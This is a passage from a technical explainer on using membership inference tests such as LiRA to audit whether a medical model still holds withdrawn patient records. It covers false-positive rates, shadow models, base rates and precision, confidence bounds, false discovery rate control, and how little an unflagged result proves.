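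Finally, the shadow data must be independent of the audited model, so that no information about the tested record leaks into the shadow models that are supposed to lack it. The shadow data can still overlap the audited model's training set, and Carlini and colleagues got the same results with and without overlap. Shokri and colleagues' method of building records by querying the audited model risks a leak, because the synthetic records may reflect whatever the model memorised. Watson and colleagues propose a shortcut that carries the same risk. An auditor who has the weights continues training the audited model on other data until it forgets its original records, and uses the result as the shadow model. If the lupus patient's record isn't fully forgotten, the model will still give it high confidence, and her calibrated score will be too low. Her score will also be too low if the auditor leaves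 her record out of a shadow model's training data but overlooks a second copy of her discharge summary, or starts from a public model already trained on it.

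## Measuring the false-positive rate on the audited model

A threshold set on shadow models has a nominal false-positive rate, say 1%. To find the rate achieved on the audited model, the auditor runs the test on records that the model certainly never trained on and calculates the percentage flagged. Interpreting that percentage for the withdrawn records is harder, because researchers use "false-positive rate" for two different quantities.

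### A rate across patients and a rate across models

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records that it never gave to the developer, and the test flags ten of them on the audited model. The false-positive rate across patients is then 1%. The lupus patient may instead want to know how likely the test would have been to flag her if the developer had trained the model without her record. That probability is a rate across models, like the 0.7% that offline LiRA gave for her score. Zhu and colleagues define LiRA's error rates this way, for one record over many training runs.

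Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give an example in which the false-positive rate measured on the audited model is far from one record's own rate. When a model has not trained on this record, the record's loss is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Every other non-member has a loss of 1, and the test flags any loss below 0.5. An auditor who runs the test on the other non-members gets no false positives, however many there are, and reports a rate of 0. Yet half of the models trained without the record would give it a loss of 0, so its own false-positive rate is one half. The auditor can't learn this from the audited model, which gives only one loss for the record.

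Shadow models can reveal this problem. About half of those trained without the record would also give it a loss of 0, so an auditor using LiRA would see that a low loss is weak evidence that the model trained on it. An auditor who relies only on comparison records would not see this. The false-positive rate across patients is still correct for a record picked at random from the same pool as the comparison records, since this record would rarely be picked. But the patients who withdrew their consent were not picked at random, so the rate may be wrong for their records.

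Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, distinguish four versions of the test by what stays fixed when a researcher repeats it:

| What stays fixed | What changes each time | What the false-positive rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training data, model and tested record | The training method, averaged over models and records |
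| The model | The tested record | One model, across records |
| The tested record | The other training data and the model | One record, across datasets |
| The tested record and the other training data | Only the randomness of training | One record, in one dataset |

The lupus patient's question belongs in the bottom row because the developer had a particular set of other patients. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) kept one dataset fixed and trained many models on it from different random starting weights, replacing the tested record with another in half of the models. They compared this with the usual method, which draws a new dataset for each model. In one experiment, on 1,000 census records and a program that generates synthetic ones, the usual method missed 94% of the records that were easy to detect in the actual dataset. For an image classifier, it missed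 40%. A record can be an outlier in one dataset and ordinary in another. The lupus patient would be ordinary if the developer had fifty other lupus patients. Guépin and colleagues measured how well tests detect members, but a record's false-positive rate depends on the rest of the data for the same reason.

Measuring the false-positive rate for a single record requires many models. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) tested each record on 100 models, 50 of which were trained on it. The record's false-positive rate came from the other 50, so it could be measured only in steps of two percentage points. An auditor with one deployed model can directly measure only the false-positive rate across records.

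### Thresholds taken from shadow models

The nominal rate can be wrong even when the shadow models match the audited model in data, architecture and training recipe. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested LiRA under these favourable conditions on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of German traffic signs, and records of shoppers' purchases. For each dataset and training recipe, they trained 256 models, each on about half of the data, and treated each model in turn as the audited one. They found the threshold that gave the nominal rate on each of the other 255 models, then applied the median of those thresholds to the audited model, which an outside auditor could also do.

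The CIFAR-10 experiments compared three training recipes. The first copied the original LiRA experiments. The second added standard measures against overfitting, namely more varied alterations of the photographs, a stronger penalty on large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. The third combined such measures with transfer learning, in which the developer starts from a model already trained on a larger dataset. The changes did not make the classifiers less accurate on new photographs, with accuracies of 93.6%, 94.1% and 97.0% respectively. The loss on new photographs was 71 times the training loss under the original recipe, but less than twice the training loss under the other two.

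| CIFAR-10 training recipe | Members found at an FPR of 0.1% | Achieved FPR when the nominal rate was 0.001% | Achieved FPR when the nominal rate was 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 0.002% ± 0.003% | 0.101% ± 0.022% |
| Measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 0.033% ± 0.466% | 0.189% ± 0.871% |
| The same with transfer learning | 0.5% | 0.017% ± 0.045% | 0.112% ± 0.056% |

The achieved rates are averages over the 256 models, with standard deviations. The column for members found uses thresholds chosen with the true labels, so it shows the test at its best. If the developer had left 100 of the hospital's records in the training data, tests with these powers would find about ten, about three, or quite possibly none of them.

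With measures against overfitting, the average achieved false-positive rate was 33 times the nominal 0.001%, and the standard deviation was 14 times the average. A single bad model would produce almost exactly these figures if the test flagged about 7.5% of its non-members and stayed near the nominal rate on the other 255 models. If the hospital's auditor were testing that model and the developer had removed all 1,000 records, the auditor would expect no flags but get about 75. The offline version of LiRA did worse, with an average of 0.262% and a standard deviation of 4.138%. By the same arithmetic, it would have flagged about two thirds of the non-members on one model.

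Precision suffered too. With measures against overfitting and a nominal rate of 0.001%, it averaged about 91% at a base rate of 10%, below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require in their critical review. At a base rate of 1%, it averaged 67%. These averages understate the loss of precision because the bad model counts as only one of 256. If the flags from all the models were pooled, only about 43% would be correct at a base rate of 10%, and 6% at a base rate of 1%.

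Transfer learning gave a lower average false-positive rate, but the errors were spread over many models, and precision at a 10% base rate fell to 71%.

A well-trained model behaves similarly on members and non-members, so their scores overlap heavily. Zhu and colleagues' theory also predicts that tests get weaker as models become less overconfident. With this overlap, a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.001% lies far out in the tail of the scores, and small differences between models can move it a long way. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that thresholds for 0.1% varied much less. Yet at that nominal rate, precision for the models with measures against overfitting was only 73% at a base rate of 10%. A stricter threshold therefore makes flags more believable if its nominal rate holds, but that rate is less likely to hold.

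The problem did not appear on every dataset. On the purchase records, the data most like the hospital's, the achieved rate was 0.001% with or without measures against overfitting. On CIFAR-100, it stayed between 0.002% and 0.006%. LiRA was worst at separating members from non-members on the traffic-sign models with transfer learning, where it flagged 0.038% of members and 0.037% of non-members, so a flag there is almost no evidence of membership. On CIFAR-10, LiRA improved when it used a single standard deviation for all photographs instead of one for each. The achieved rate was then 0.002% under all three recipes, and with measures against overfitting, the attack also found nearly three times as many members.

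These experiments gave the auditor better conditions than most audits will, because the shadow models and the audited model were trained with the same code on data from the same pool. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* had already found that thresholds transfer poorly between datasets and between architectures.

### Flags that change from run to run

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also checked whether LiRA identifies the same records each time. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times with the measures against overfitting, changing only the random seeds and training 256 new models in each run. For each run, they listed the photographs that LiRA caught, at a nominal rate of 0.001%, in at least one of the models trained on them. On average, about 50% of the photographs on either of two runs' lists were on both. Across all twelve runs, 4,833 photographs appeared on at least one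 list and only 367 appeared on all twelve, an overlap of 7.6%. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, the overlap was 15%. When the researchers also changed details such as the architecture or the batch size, the overlap fell as low as 2.5%.

Requiring a photograph to appear on all twelve lists is a harsh standard, since each added run can shrink the overlap but never increase it. Other tests have the same problem, though. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by the researchers, compared six membership tests and found overlaps below 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Only the plain loss test was consistent, and it repeats its false positives as consistently as its correct flags.

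The flags are correct despite the instability, since every photograph on the lists was in the training data of the models where LiRA flagged it. But which members the test can find depends partly on chance in training. One of the hospital's patient records could trigger a flag on one version of the diagnostic model and not on the next, even though the developer trained both on it. Each run replaced both the audited model and the shadow models, so the experiment does not show how much the flags would change if only the shadow models were new.

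LiRA ranked photographs more consistently across runs than it flagged them. The correlation between the full rankings from different runs averaged about 0.83. About 70% of the photographs that dropped out of the top 1% in some run were still in the top 3%, so much of the disagreement comes from records close to the cut-off. An auditor who reports each patient's rank as well as the flag lets the developer and the hospital see which findings are marginal.

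### How many known non-members a claim needs

Suppose the test flags none of n known non-members. The true rate p may still be above zero. If the records are independent draws from the same population, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one false positive. Finding no false positives among 3,000 non-members supports a bound of 0.1%, and a bound of 0.001% would require finding none among 300,000. The hospital's 1,000 spare records could support a bound of 0.3% at best.

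If the test does flag some of the non-members, an exact binomial interval (also known as a Clopper–Pearson interval) extends the calculation. For k flags among n records, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer flags would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i records out of n. Standard statistical software solves this equation directly. Each false positive raises the number of records that the auditor needs:

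| False positives seen | Non-members needed to support an FPR of 0.1% | Non-members needed to support an FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 780,000 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 1,700,000 |

A lower limit is also useful because it shows whether the true rate could be as low as the nominal one. To set both limits, the auditor replaces the 5% with 2.5% at each end. The ten flags among the hospital's 1,000 spare records give a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. This is consistent with the nominal 1%, but the true rate could be almost twice as high.

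Carlini and colleagues recommend judging tests at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. A hospital can support a claim of 0.1% with several thousand spare records, but few auditors will ever have enough to support 0.001%. Even the CIFAR-10 experiments had too few non-members to support that rate for any single model. Each model had about 25,000, so one false positive amounts to a rate of 0.004%, and finding none supports an upper limit no lower than 0.012%. The upper limit for a single record is higher still. If LiRA does not flag the lupus patient on any of the 128 shadow models trained without her record, the upper limit on her own false-positive rate is 2.3%.

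The auditor must also use separate records to set a threshold and to measure its false-positive rate. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues set the threshold for a 0.001% false-positive rate on the audited model itself, LiRA had no false positives and 100% precision at every base rate. This was inevitable because the threshold was above the score of every non-member they had. A new non-member would still have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of scoring higher than all of them, which is four times the nominal rate. Ye and colleagues criticise studies that try every possible threshold and report the results, because a real attacker has to choose one beforehand.

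The formulas assume independent records. Five admissions of the same patient give less information than admissions of five different patients, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Pooling results from many shadow models creates a similar problem. The 256 CIFAR-10 models gave about 6.4 million tests of non-members, but most of the false positives may have come from one model.

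An auditor needs few records to detect a large error in the false-positive rate on the audited model. If the true rate were 7.5% on the model the hospital's auditor is testing, the chance that 100 known non-members would produce no flags would be only 0.04%. Even a small set of spare records is therefore worth using when the threshold comes from shadow models.

### Non-members that resemble a member

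An overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate in some groups. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10.5% of psychiatric patients, who make up 5% of all patients, and 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is 1%, as intended. But if most of the people who withdrew their consent came from the psychiatric ward, the false-positive rate for that group is close to 10.5%.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) identified non-members that closely resemble a member as a particular problem. They started with the training photographs that a test had flagged as members with the highest confidence. For each one, they searched another public collection for photographs of the same kind of object whose representations in the audited model's last hidden layer were most similar to that of the training photograph. They then ran the test on these lookalikes.

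On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, LiRA's false-positive rate was 0.034% and 0.011% for ordinary non-members, but about 1.1% for the lookalikes on both, which is 32 and 103 times as high. With the calibrated loss from Watson and colleagues, the rate on one of these classifiers was 1,842 times as high for lookalikes as for ordinary non-members. On photographs of house numbers, LiRA's rate only tripled, from 1.3% to 4%. On one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, LiRA flagged only 0.57% of all members at roughly the same threshold, so a lookalike of a flagged photograph was about twice as likely to be flagged as a typical member.

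Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can show that a model has memorised something about a small group of similar records, but not which of those records it trained on. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers were badly overfitted, with about 98% accuracy on training photographs and 58% and 75% on new ones, so the ratios may be smaller for a less overfitted model. But the effect does not seem to require severe overfitting. They also created lookalikes by altering a non-member's pixels until the model's internal representation of it almost matched that of a flagged member. On a classifier of handwritten digits that got 97.7% of new images right, this raised LiRA's false-positive rate twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1%.

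They then imagined how a developer could use this in court. The auditor gives the judge a list of records that the developer supposedly used, with data showing that the test has a low false-positive rate. The judge passes the list to the developer, who finds similar records and doesn't need to know how the test works to do so. Everyone has to agree that these new records are non-members, for example because they date from after the training. The judge runs the auditor's test on them and dismisses the case if the false-positive rate is far above the auditor's claim. In the hospital's dispute, the developer might bring the records of a hundred lupus patients of the same age and sex whom the hospital admitted after the model was finished.

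Rezaei and Liu point to forensic science for support. DNA analysts adjust the probability of a chance match to the relevant population, because genetic variants are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. In studies of firearms examiners, the false-positive rate was 0.02% when the gun that fired the bullet was always among the options, and 1.5% when it might be missing.

The developer's argument has a weakness, however. A lookalike of the lupus patient scores like a member because the model trained on her record or on one very similar to it. If the developer removed her record and had nothing similar, this effect would not explain a high score for her. The lookalikes' high scores therefore support only the narrower defence that the model learned from another patient's similar record or from another copy of hers. The developer can search its training data for such a record, but a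 judge who dismissed the case on the false-positive rates alone would never ask for that search. Rezaei and Liu accept the use of membership tests in an investigation that goes on to collect other evidence, and in cases where other information rules out similar records.

### Checks on the hospital's model

The auditor should choose the comparison patients before seeing any scores, and match them to the withdrawn patients on anything that could affect the model's confidence, such as diagnosis, ward, age, length of record and year of admission. The match can also be too close. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) proposes judging a photograph against similar ones on the audited model alone, without shadow models. In its tests, slightly altered versions of a training photograph scored like members, while heavily altered versions scored much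 more like non-members. Real photographs of the same class that the developer had held back from training also worked well as comparisons. For the lupus patient, the equivalent would be other lupus patients whose records the hospital never supplied, leaving out any copy of her own discharge summary.

An auditor who takes non-members from another source has to check that none of them were in the training data. CINIC-10, which Rezaei and Liu searched for images similar to CIFAR-10 photographs, includes CIFAR-10 photographs. Rita and colleagues removed these before using the collection. A regional database that includes the hospital's own patients would cause the same problem, because the auditor would count some correct flags as false positives.

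Next, the auditor should count false positives separately for each group that is common among the withdrawn patients, and give an exact interval for each. Small groups will have wide intervals. If none of 60 psychiatric patients is flagged, the 95% upper limit for that group is still 5%, whatever the hospital-wide rate. An auditor who checks 20 groups should expect about one of these upper limits to be too low by chance, and can use a higher confidence level to allow for this. It also makes sense to test lookalikes of the flagged patients now, before the developer does.

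The auditor should then repeat the test with a new set of shadow models. If the test flags a patient every time, that is stronger evidence of membership than a single flag. But a rule such as "flag a patient only if four out of five runs agree" is a new test with its own false-positive rate, which the auditor also has to measure on the known non-members. Each repetition takes as much training time as the first test.

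New shadow models can show that a patient's score varies widely, but they can't measure how often the developer's training process would lead to a false flag for her. For that, the developer would have to retrain the model repeatedly without her record, keeping the other data the same. The developer would need 59 retrained models with no flags to bring the 95% upper limit on her false-positive rate below 5%. If each model takes a week to train, that is more than a year of computing for one patient.

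## From a false-positive rate to the chance that a flagged record was used

Suppose an auditor has shown that the test wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, and the test flags the lupus patient. The 0.1% is the chance that the test flags a record that was not used. The chance that a flagged record was not used can be much higher if few of the tested records are members, because the false flags from many non-members can outnumber the correct flags from a few members. A reader who concludes that there is a 99.9% chance that the developer used her record has confused these two probabilities, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

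### Precision and the odds of membership

Let π be the base rate. Of all the tested records, a share π × TPR are members that the test flags, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are non-members that it flags. By Bayes' rule, precision is the flagged members divided by everything flagged:

precision = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Dividing the flagged members by the flagged non-members instead gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

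odds that a flagged record is a member = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

A flag therefore multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. If the test finds 10.27% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a flag multiplies these odds by about 103. The odds become 103 to 99, a 51% chance of membership.

The first row below uses that power, which LiRA had against the overfitted CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. The other rows use LiRA's power against the classifiers trained to limit overfitting, without and then with transfer learning. The false-positive rate is 0.1% in every row.

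| TPR | TPR/FPR | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.27% | 103 | 9% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| 2.72% | 27 | 3% | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| 0.52% | 5.2 | 0.5% | 5% | 37% | 84% |

At the same false-positive rate, a flag can be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, depending on the base rate. To reach the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues ask for, a flag has to multiply the odds that a record was used by 171 if the base rate is 10%, and by 1,881 if it is 1%. At the 1% base rate, the best of these tests would need a false-positive rate below about 0.0055% to reach that precision, even if a stricter threshold didn't reduce its power. Showing that the rate is that low would require testing about 55,000 known non-members with no false positives.

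Uncertainty about the false-positive rate makes precision uncertain too. In the hospital's original audit, with a power of 40% and a base rate of 10%, precision was 82% if the false-positive rate was exactly 1%. But ten flags among 1,000 spare records are consistent with any rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so precision could be anywhere from about 71% to 90%.

### Using the score instead of the flag

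TPR/FPR is the right multiplier for the odds when an auditor knows only that the test flagged a record. It averages over every score beyond the threshold, from marginal to extreme. An auditor who knows the record's score can instead multiply the odds by LiRA's likelihood ratio for that score.

The lupus patient's score of 3.48 had a likelihood ratio of about 21. At a base rate of 1%, this gives her record an 18% chance of being a member. Suppose the auditor had instead set the threshold exactly at her score and used only the flag. About 51% of models trained with her record would score at least that high, compared with about 0.7% of models trained without it. The flag would seem to multiply the odds by 77, for a 44% chance of membership. That is too high, because it treats her record as if it could have had any score above 3.48. For a record far beyond the threshold, the flag understates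 the evidence.

The likelihood ratio is harder to check, however. An auditor can measure a false-positive rate by counting flags among known non-members, but the likelihood ratio depends on the heights of two fitted curves, one of them far out in its tail. If models trained without the lupus record really averaged 1.5 instead of 1.0, the ratio would fall from 21 to 7 and the chance of membership from 18% to about 7%. The likelihood ratio is the better choice for a single patient if the shadow models closely match the audited one. TPR/FPR is safer for a list of flagged records, or when the auditor doubts the curves.

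### Why laboratory tests look better

Most published tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, so the odds that a record is a member start at 1 to 1. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that an equal split is unrealistic where membership matters most. In their example, a model is trained on data from patients admitted to a hospital with symptoms during an epidemic, and the non-members are everyone else in the city or district. They change the membership game so that the tested record is a member with a chosen probability, and they recommend reporting precision as well as the usual measures.

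One of those measures is membership advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. In a calculation by Jayaraman and colleagues, a test finds about 99% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so its advantage is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But with 100 non-members for every member, only about half of the records it flags are members.

They also measured the effect on models trained on shoppers' purchases. The table gives the highest average precision that each test reached:

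| Test | 1 non-member per member | 2 per member | 10 per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 73% | 58% | 21% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack model | 73% | 62% | 33% |
| Merlin | 93% | 84% | 70% |
| Morgan | 98% | 99% | 98% |

The paper introduces two tests, Merlin and Morgan. Merlin adds a little random noise to the record 100 times and counts how often the loss goes up, on the theory that training leaves a member near a low point of the loss. Morgan also requires the record's loss to fall within a chosen range. The loss test did badly because almost 10% of non-members had a loss of zero, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate much below 10%.

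Morgan's precision barely changed, which shows that flags can be reliable even when the base rate is low. But at that setting, it identified only about 0.1% of members. If the developer had left 100 of the hospital's records in the training data, a test with that power would probably flag none of them.

An auditor can convert a published precision to another base rate with the odds formula. If precision is 95% when the test set has equal numbers of members and non-members, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 19. At a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, so precision falls to 68%. To keep 95% at that base rate, the test would have needed a precision of 99.4% in the laboratory. When Jebreel and colleagues recalculated published results this way for their critical review, only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset reached 95%. One of those 16 had a precision of 100% based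 on identifying a single member.

Tests on equal numbers of members and non-members remain common. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still reports accuracy on such balanced sets, alongside power at low false-positive rates. It also reports the share of non-members that a test can rule out while still catching, say, 99.9% of members. This measure is meant for screening, in which a copyright owner wants to miss almost no infringing items. Low precision is tolerable in that setting because the owner uses flags only to choose which items to investigate by other means.

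### Where a base rate can come from

The auditor has to estimate the base rate from evidence outside the model and the test, and the best sources are documents that show what went into training. A data inventory for the retraining run might list 100 of the withdrawn record numbers, or an access log might show that the training job opened an old archive containing those 100 records. In either case, the auditor should split the records into two groups. The base rate would be high for the 100 and low for the other 900, so a flagged record would be more likely to have been used if it was among the 100.

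The developer's statement that it removed everything is also evidence, but the developer benefits from a low base rate and the hospital from a high one. The developer's record on earlier deletion requests would be more useful than either side's assurances. The auditor must not count the same evidence twice. If the hospital became suspicious of certain records because the model was oddly confident about them, the auditor cannot use that suspicion to raise the base rate and then use the same confidence as the test score.

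Deletion failures also tend to affect many records at once. A base rate of 10% could mean that about 100 of the 1,000 records are still in the training data, or that there is a 10% chance that the developer ignored the request and kept them all. The arithmetic for a single flag is the same in both cases, but it is very different for the whole batch. In the second case, a test with 40% power and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 400 records if the developer had kept everything and about ten if it had removed everything.

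In some cases, the number of flags can itself provide an estimate of the base rate:

π = (share of tested records flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the hospital's audit, 4.9% of the records were flagged, so the estimated base rate is (4.9 − 1) ÷ (40 − 1), or 10%, which is correct. But the auditor has to know the test's power on the audited model, and can measure it only with records known to be members. If the power were 20% instead of 40%, the same 49 flags would imply a base rate of about 21%.

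Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues recommend considering several plausible values when the base rate is unknown. An auditor can report precision at each value, as in the table of worked examples, along with the base rate at which precision reaches 95%. For the three tests in that table, these are 16%, 41% and 79%. A judge or regulator can then compare the required base rate with the documents in the case without having to accept the auditor's guess.

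### Testing thousands of records

Suppose the withdrawals grow to 10,000 records, and the developer removes every one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test will still flag about ten. The chance that it flags at least one is more than 99.99%, so a single flag in such an audit is no evidence that the developer kept any of the records.

Even a higher count, such as 25 flags, would show only that some assumption is wrong, which could be the developer's claim or the auditor's false-positive rate. If there are no members and the flags are independent, the chance of 25 or more flags is about 1 in 20,000 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But a true rate of 0.25% would produce 25 flags on average, again with no members. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues' measurements showed that an error of that size is quite possible when thresholds come from shadow models.

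Instead of relying on the nominal rate, the auditor can compare the withdrawn records with known non-members on the same model. Suppose the test flags 25 of the 10,000 withdrawn records and none of the hospital's 1,000 spare records. If both groups had the same chance of a flag, the chance that all 25 flags would fall among the withdrawn records is (10/11)²⁵, or about 9%, so the result is weak evidence. With 3,000 spare records and no flags among them, that chance would be (10/13)²⁵, or about 0.14%, which is hard to attribute to luck. The spare records still have to be similar to the withdrawn ones.

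The figure of 1 in 20,000 also assumes that the flags are independent. Flags on one model are not, because the auditor tests every record on the same model, with the same shadow models and threshold. If that model happens to be more confident on new patients than the shadow models are, the scores of many non-members move towards the threshold together.

Suppose nine models in ten have a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the tenth has 0.55%. The average is still 0.1%, but the tenth model would flag about 55 of the 10,000 non-members. The chance of 25 or more flags from a model picked at random is therefore about 10%, roughly 2,000 times what the calculation assuming independence gives.

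### Controlling the share of false flags

An auditor who must list suspected records can set a limit on the share of wrong entries. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged records that are non-members, counted as zero when the test flags nothing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) warn in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that calibrating a test to a chosen false-positive rate for each record does not by itself limit the false discovery rate when an auditor tests many records.

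The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. To apply it to m tested records with n known non-members for comparison and a target rate of α, an auditor would:

1. Give each tested record a p-value, (1 + the number of comparison records that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1).
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k × α/m.
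4. Flag the k records with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

In the hospital's first audit, a 1% threshold produced 49 flags among 1,000 records. Even if every record were a non-member, that threshold would produce only about ten flags on average, so the auditor can estimate that at most about 20% of the 49 flags are false. The procedure picks the loosest threshold at which this estimate is no more than α, without using the base rate or the test's power.

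Controlling the false discovery rate also protects a developer who complied. If none of the tested records are members, every flag is false, so keeping the false discovery rate below 10% also keeps the chance of flagging at least one record below 10%. By contrast, with a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1% and 10,000 records, at least one false flag is almost certain.

The number of comparison records limits what the procedure can find. With 1,000 comparison records, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. For 1,000 tested records and a target of 10%, that is small enough only if k is at least ten, so the procedure will flag either nobody or at least ten patients. If the developer had missed only one record, this audit could not flag it on its own. Doing so would take about 10,000 comparison records.

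### What Zhao and colleagues guarantee

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, built a version of this procedure that works with existing membership tests. In the version they describe in detail, they train shadow models and an attack model on auxiliary data, as Shokri and colleagues did, and use the attack model's output as the score. They calculate p-values by comparing scores with those of held-out non-members, then adjust the p-values so that they flag the same records as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

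Zhao and colleagues state two guarantees. The chance that a non-member has a p-value of α or less is at most α, and the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of tested records that are non-members. The first requires the tested non-member and the comparison records to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. They assume that the auxiliary data come from the same distribution as the training data. The hospital would violate this assumption if its withdrawn patients were unusual.

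The comparison scores come from the shadow models, while the tested record's score comes from the audited model, so the scores may not be exchangeable even if the records are. The guarantee therefore also requires the shadow models to behave like the audited model on non-members. This assumption fails when a threshold from shadow models does not transfer. An auditor with spare records can avoid this problem by running them through the audited model and using those scores for comparison.

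Zhao and colleagues experimented on image classifiers and report that the false discovery rate was "mostly bounded" by the target. With LiRA on CIFAR-10, a target of 15% and non-members making up half of the tested records, the rate was 14.5%. Taken literally, the second guarantee would allow only 7.5%. They do not explain the difference, but they may have defined the target in the experiment as the bound itself. Their plots of the false discovery rate use sets with 25% or 50% non-members, while in most audits of deletions non-members should be the large majority. They also tested sets with up to ten non-members per member, but for these they reported only the AUC, which does not depend on the base rate.

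### A shared comparison set

The p-values in these methods are not independent, because every tested record is compared with the same non-members. If those non-members happen to have low scores, all the p-values are too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proved that this is a form of positive dependence, in which the p-values tend to rise and fall together. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this condition, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

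However, the guarantee is an average over all the comparison sets the auditor could have drawn. Bates and colleagues note that this may be enough for someone who runs many separate audits, but that someone committed to one comparison set may want a stronger guarantee. With 1,000 comparison records and a p-value cut-off of 1%, the true false-positive rate for a particular set will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The average does not help a developer who faces only one audit and gets an unlucky draw. The simplest way to narrow the range is to use a larger comparison set.

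### Estimating the base rate from the p-values

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is stricter than it needs to be when many of the tested records are members, because it allows for the possibility that none are. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, correct for this by estimating the share of non-members from the p-values. Non-members' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members' p-values cluster near 0, so nearly all the p-values close to 1 belong to non-members. If 90 of the hospital's 1,000 withdrawn records had p-values above 0.9, about 900 of the records would be non-members. Liu and colleagues use a more refined estimate of how densely the p-values are packed at 1, multiply every p-value by the estimated share of non-members, and then run the usual procedure.

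The comparison scores come from the audited model, so the method needs no shadow models. It was tested on Wikipedia texts and the language model Pythia-1.4B with a target false discovery rate of 5%. The measured rate was 4.9%, compared with 13.1% for a rival method that also aims to control it. The proof holds only as the number of tested records approaches infinity, and only if the comparison records and the tested non-members come from the same distribution. A mismatch would also distort the estimate of the base rate. If the withdrawn patients were simply easier to diagnose than the comparison patients, their p-values would be low, and the method would count some of them as members.

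Strict targets also leave very little power. With a target of 10%, Liu and colleagues identified between 1.7% and 5.9% of the members for one language model, depending on the score they used. The unmodified procedure identified between 0.5% and 1.7%. With a target of 30%, they identified between 29% and 53%, but almost a third of the flagged records could be wrong.

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over the whole list, so an individual patient's chance of having been in the training data can be higher or lower than 90%. The records with the most extreme scores are usually more likely to have been used than the average record on the list, and those that only just made the list are less likely. If the lupus patient is near the bottom of a list of 40, her chance could be well below 90%, and the auditor would need her likelihood ratio and a base rate to estimate it.

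## What it means when the audit finds nothing

An auditor tests the hospital's 1,000 withdrawn records and flags none of them. That result alone is not enough for the hospital to tell its patients that their data is gone, or for the developer to get a certificate that says so. The null hypothesis of a standard membership test is that the record was not used in training. Failing to reject this hypothesis does not prove it, because a test with little power fails to reject it for nearly every record, used or not.

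The value of an unflagged result depends on the missed-detection rate, 1 − TPR. The odds formula for flagged records has a counterpart for unflagged ones:

odds that an unflagged record is a member = π/(1 − π) × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)

On the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with measures to reduce overfitting, LiRA found 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If that test doesn't flag a record, the odds that the record is a member are multiplied by 0.973/0.999, or about 0.974. A record with a 10% chance of being in the training data before the test still has a 9.8% chance afterwards.

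### How many records a clean result can hide

If the developer kept one withdrawn record, a test with this power misses it 97% of the time. If the developer kept fifty, and the test detects each one independently, the chance that all fifty escape is 0.973⁵⁰, or about 25%. The auditor can also run this calculation backwards to find the largest number of retained records, m, that would still have a 5% chance of producing no flags:

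(1 − TPR)^m = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/TPR

With the unrounded power of 2.723%, m is 108. At 95% confidence, an audit that flags none of the 1,000 records cannot rule out that 108 of them are still in the training data.

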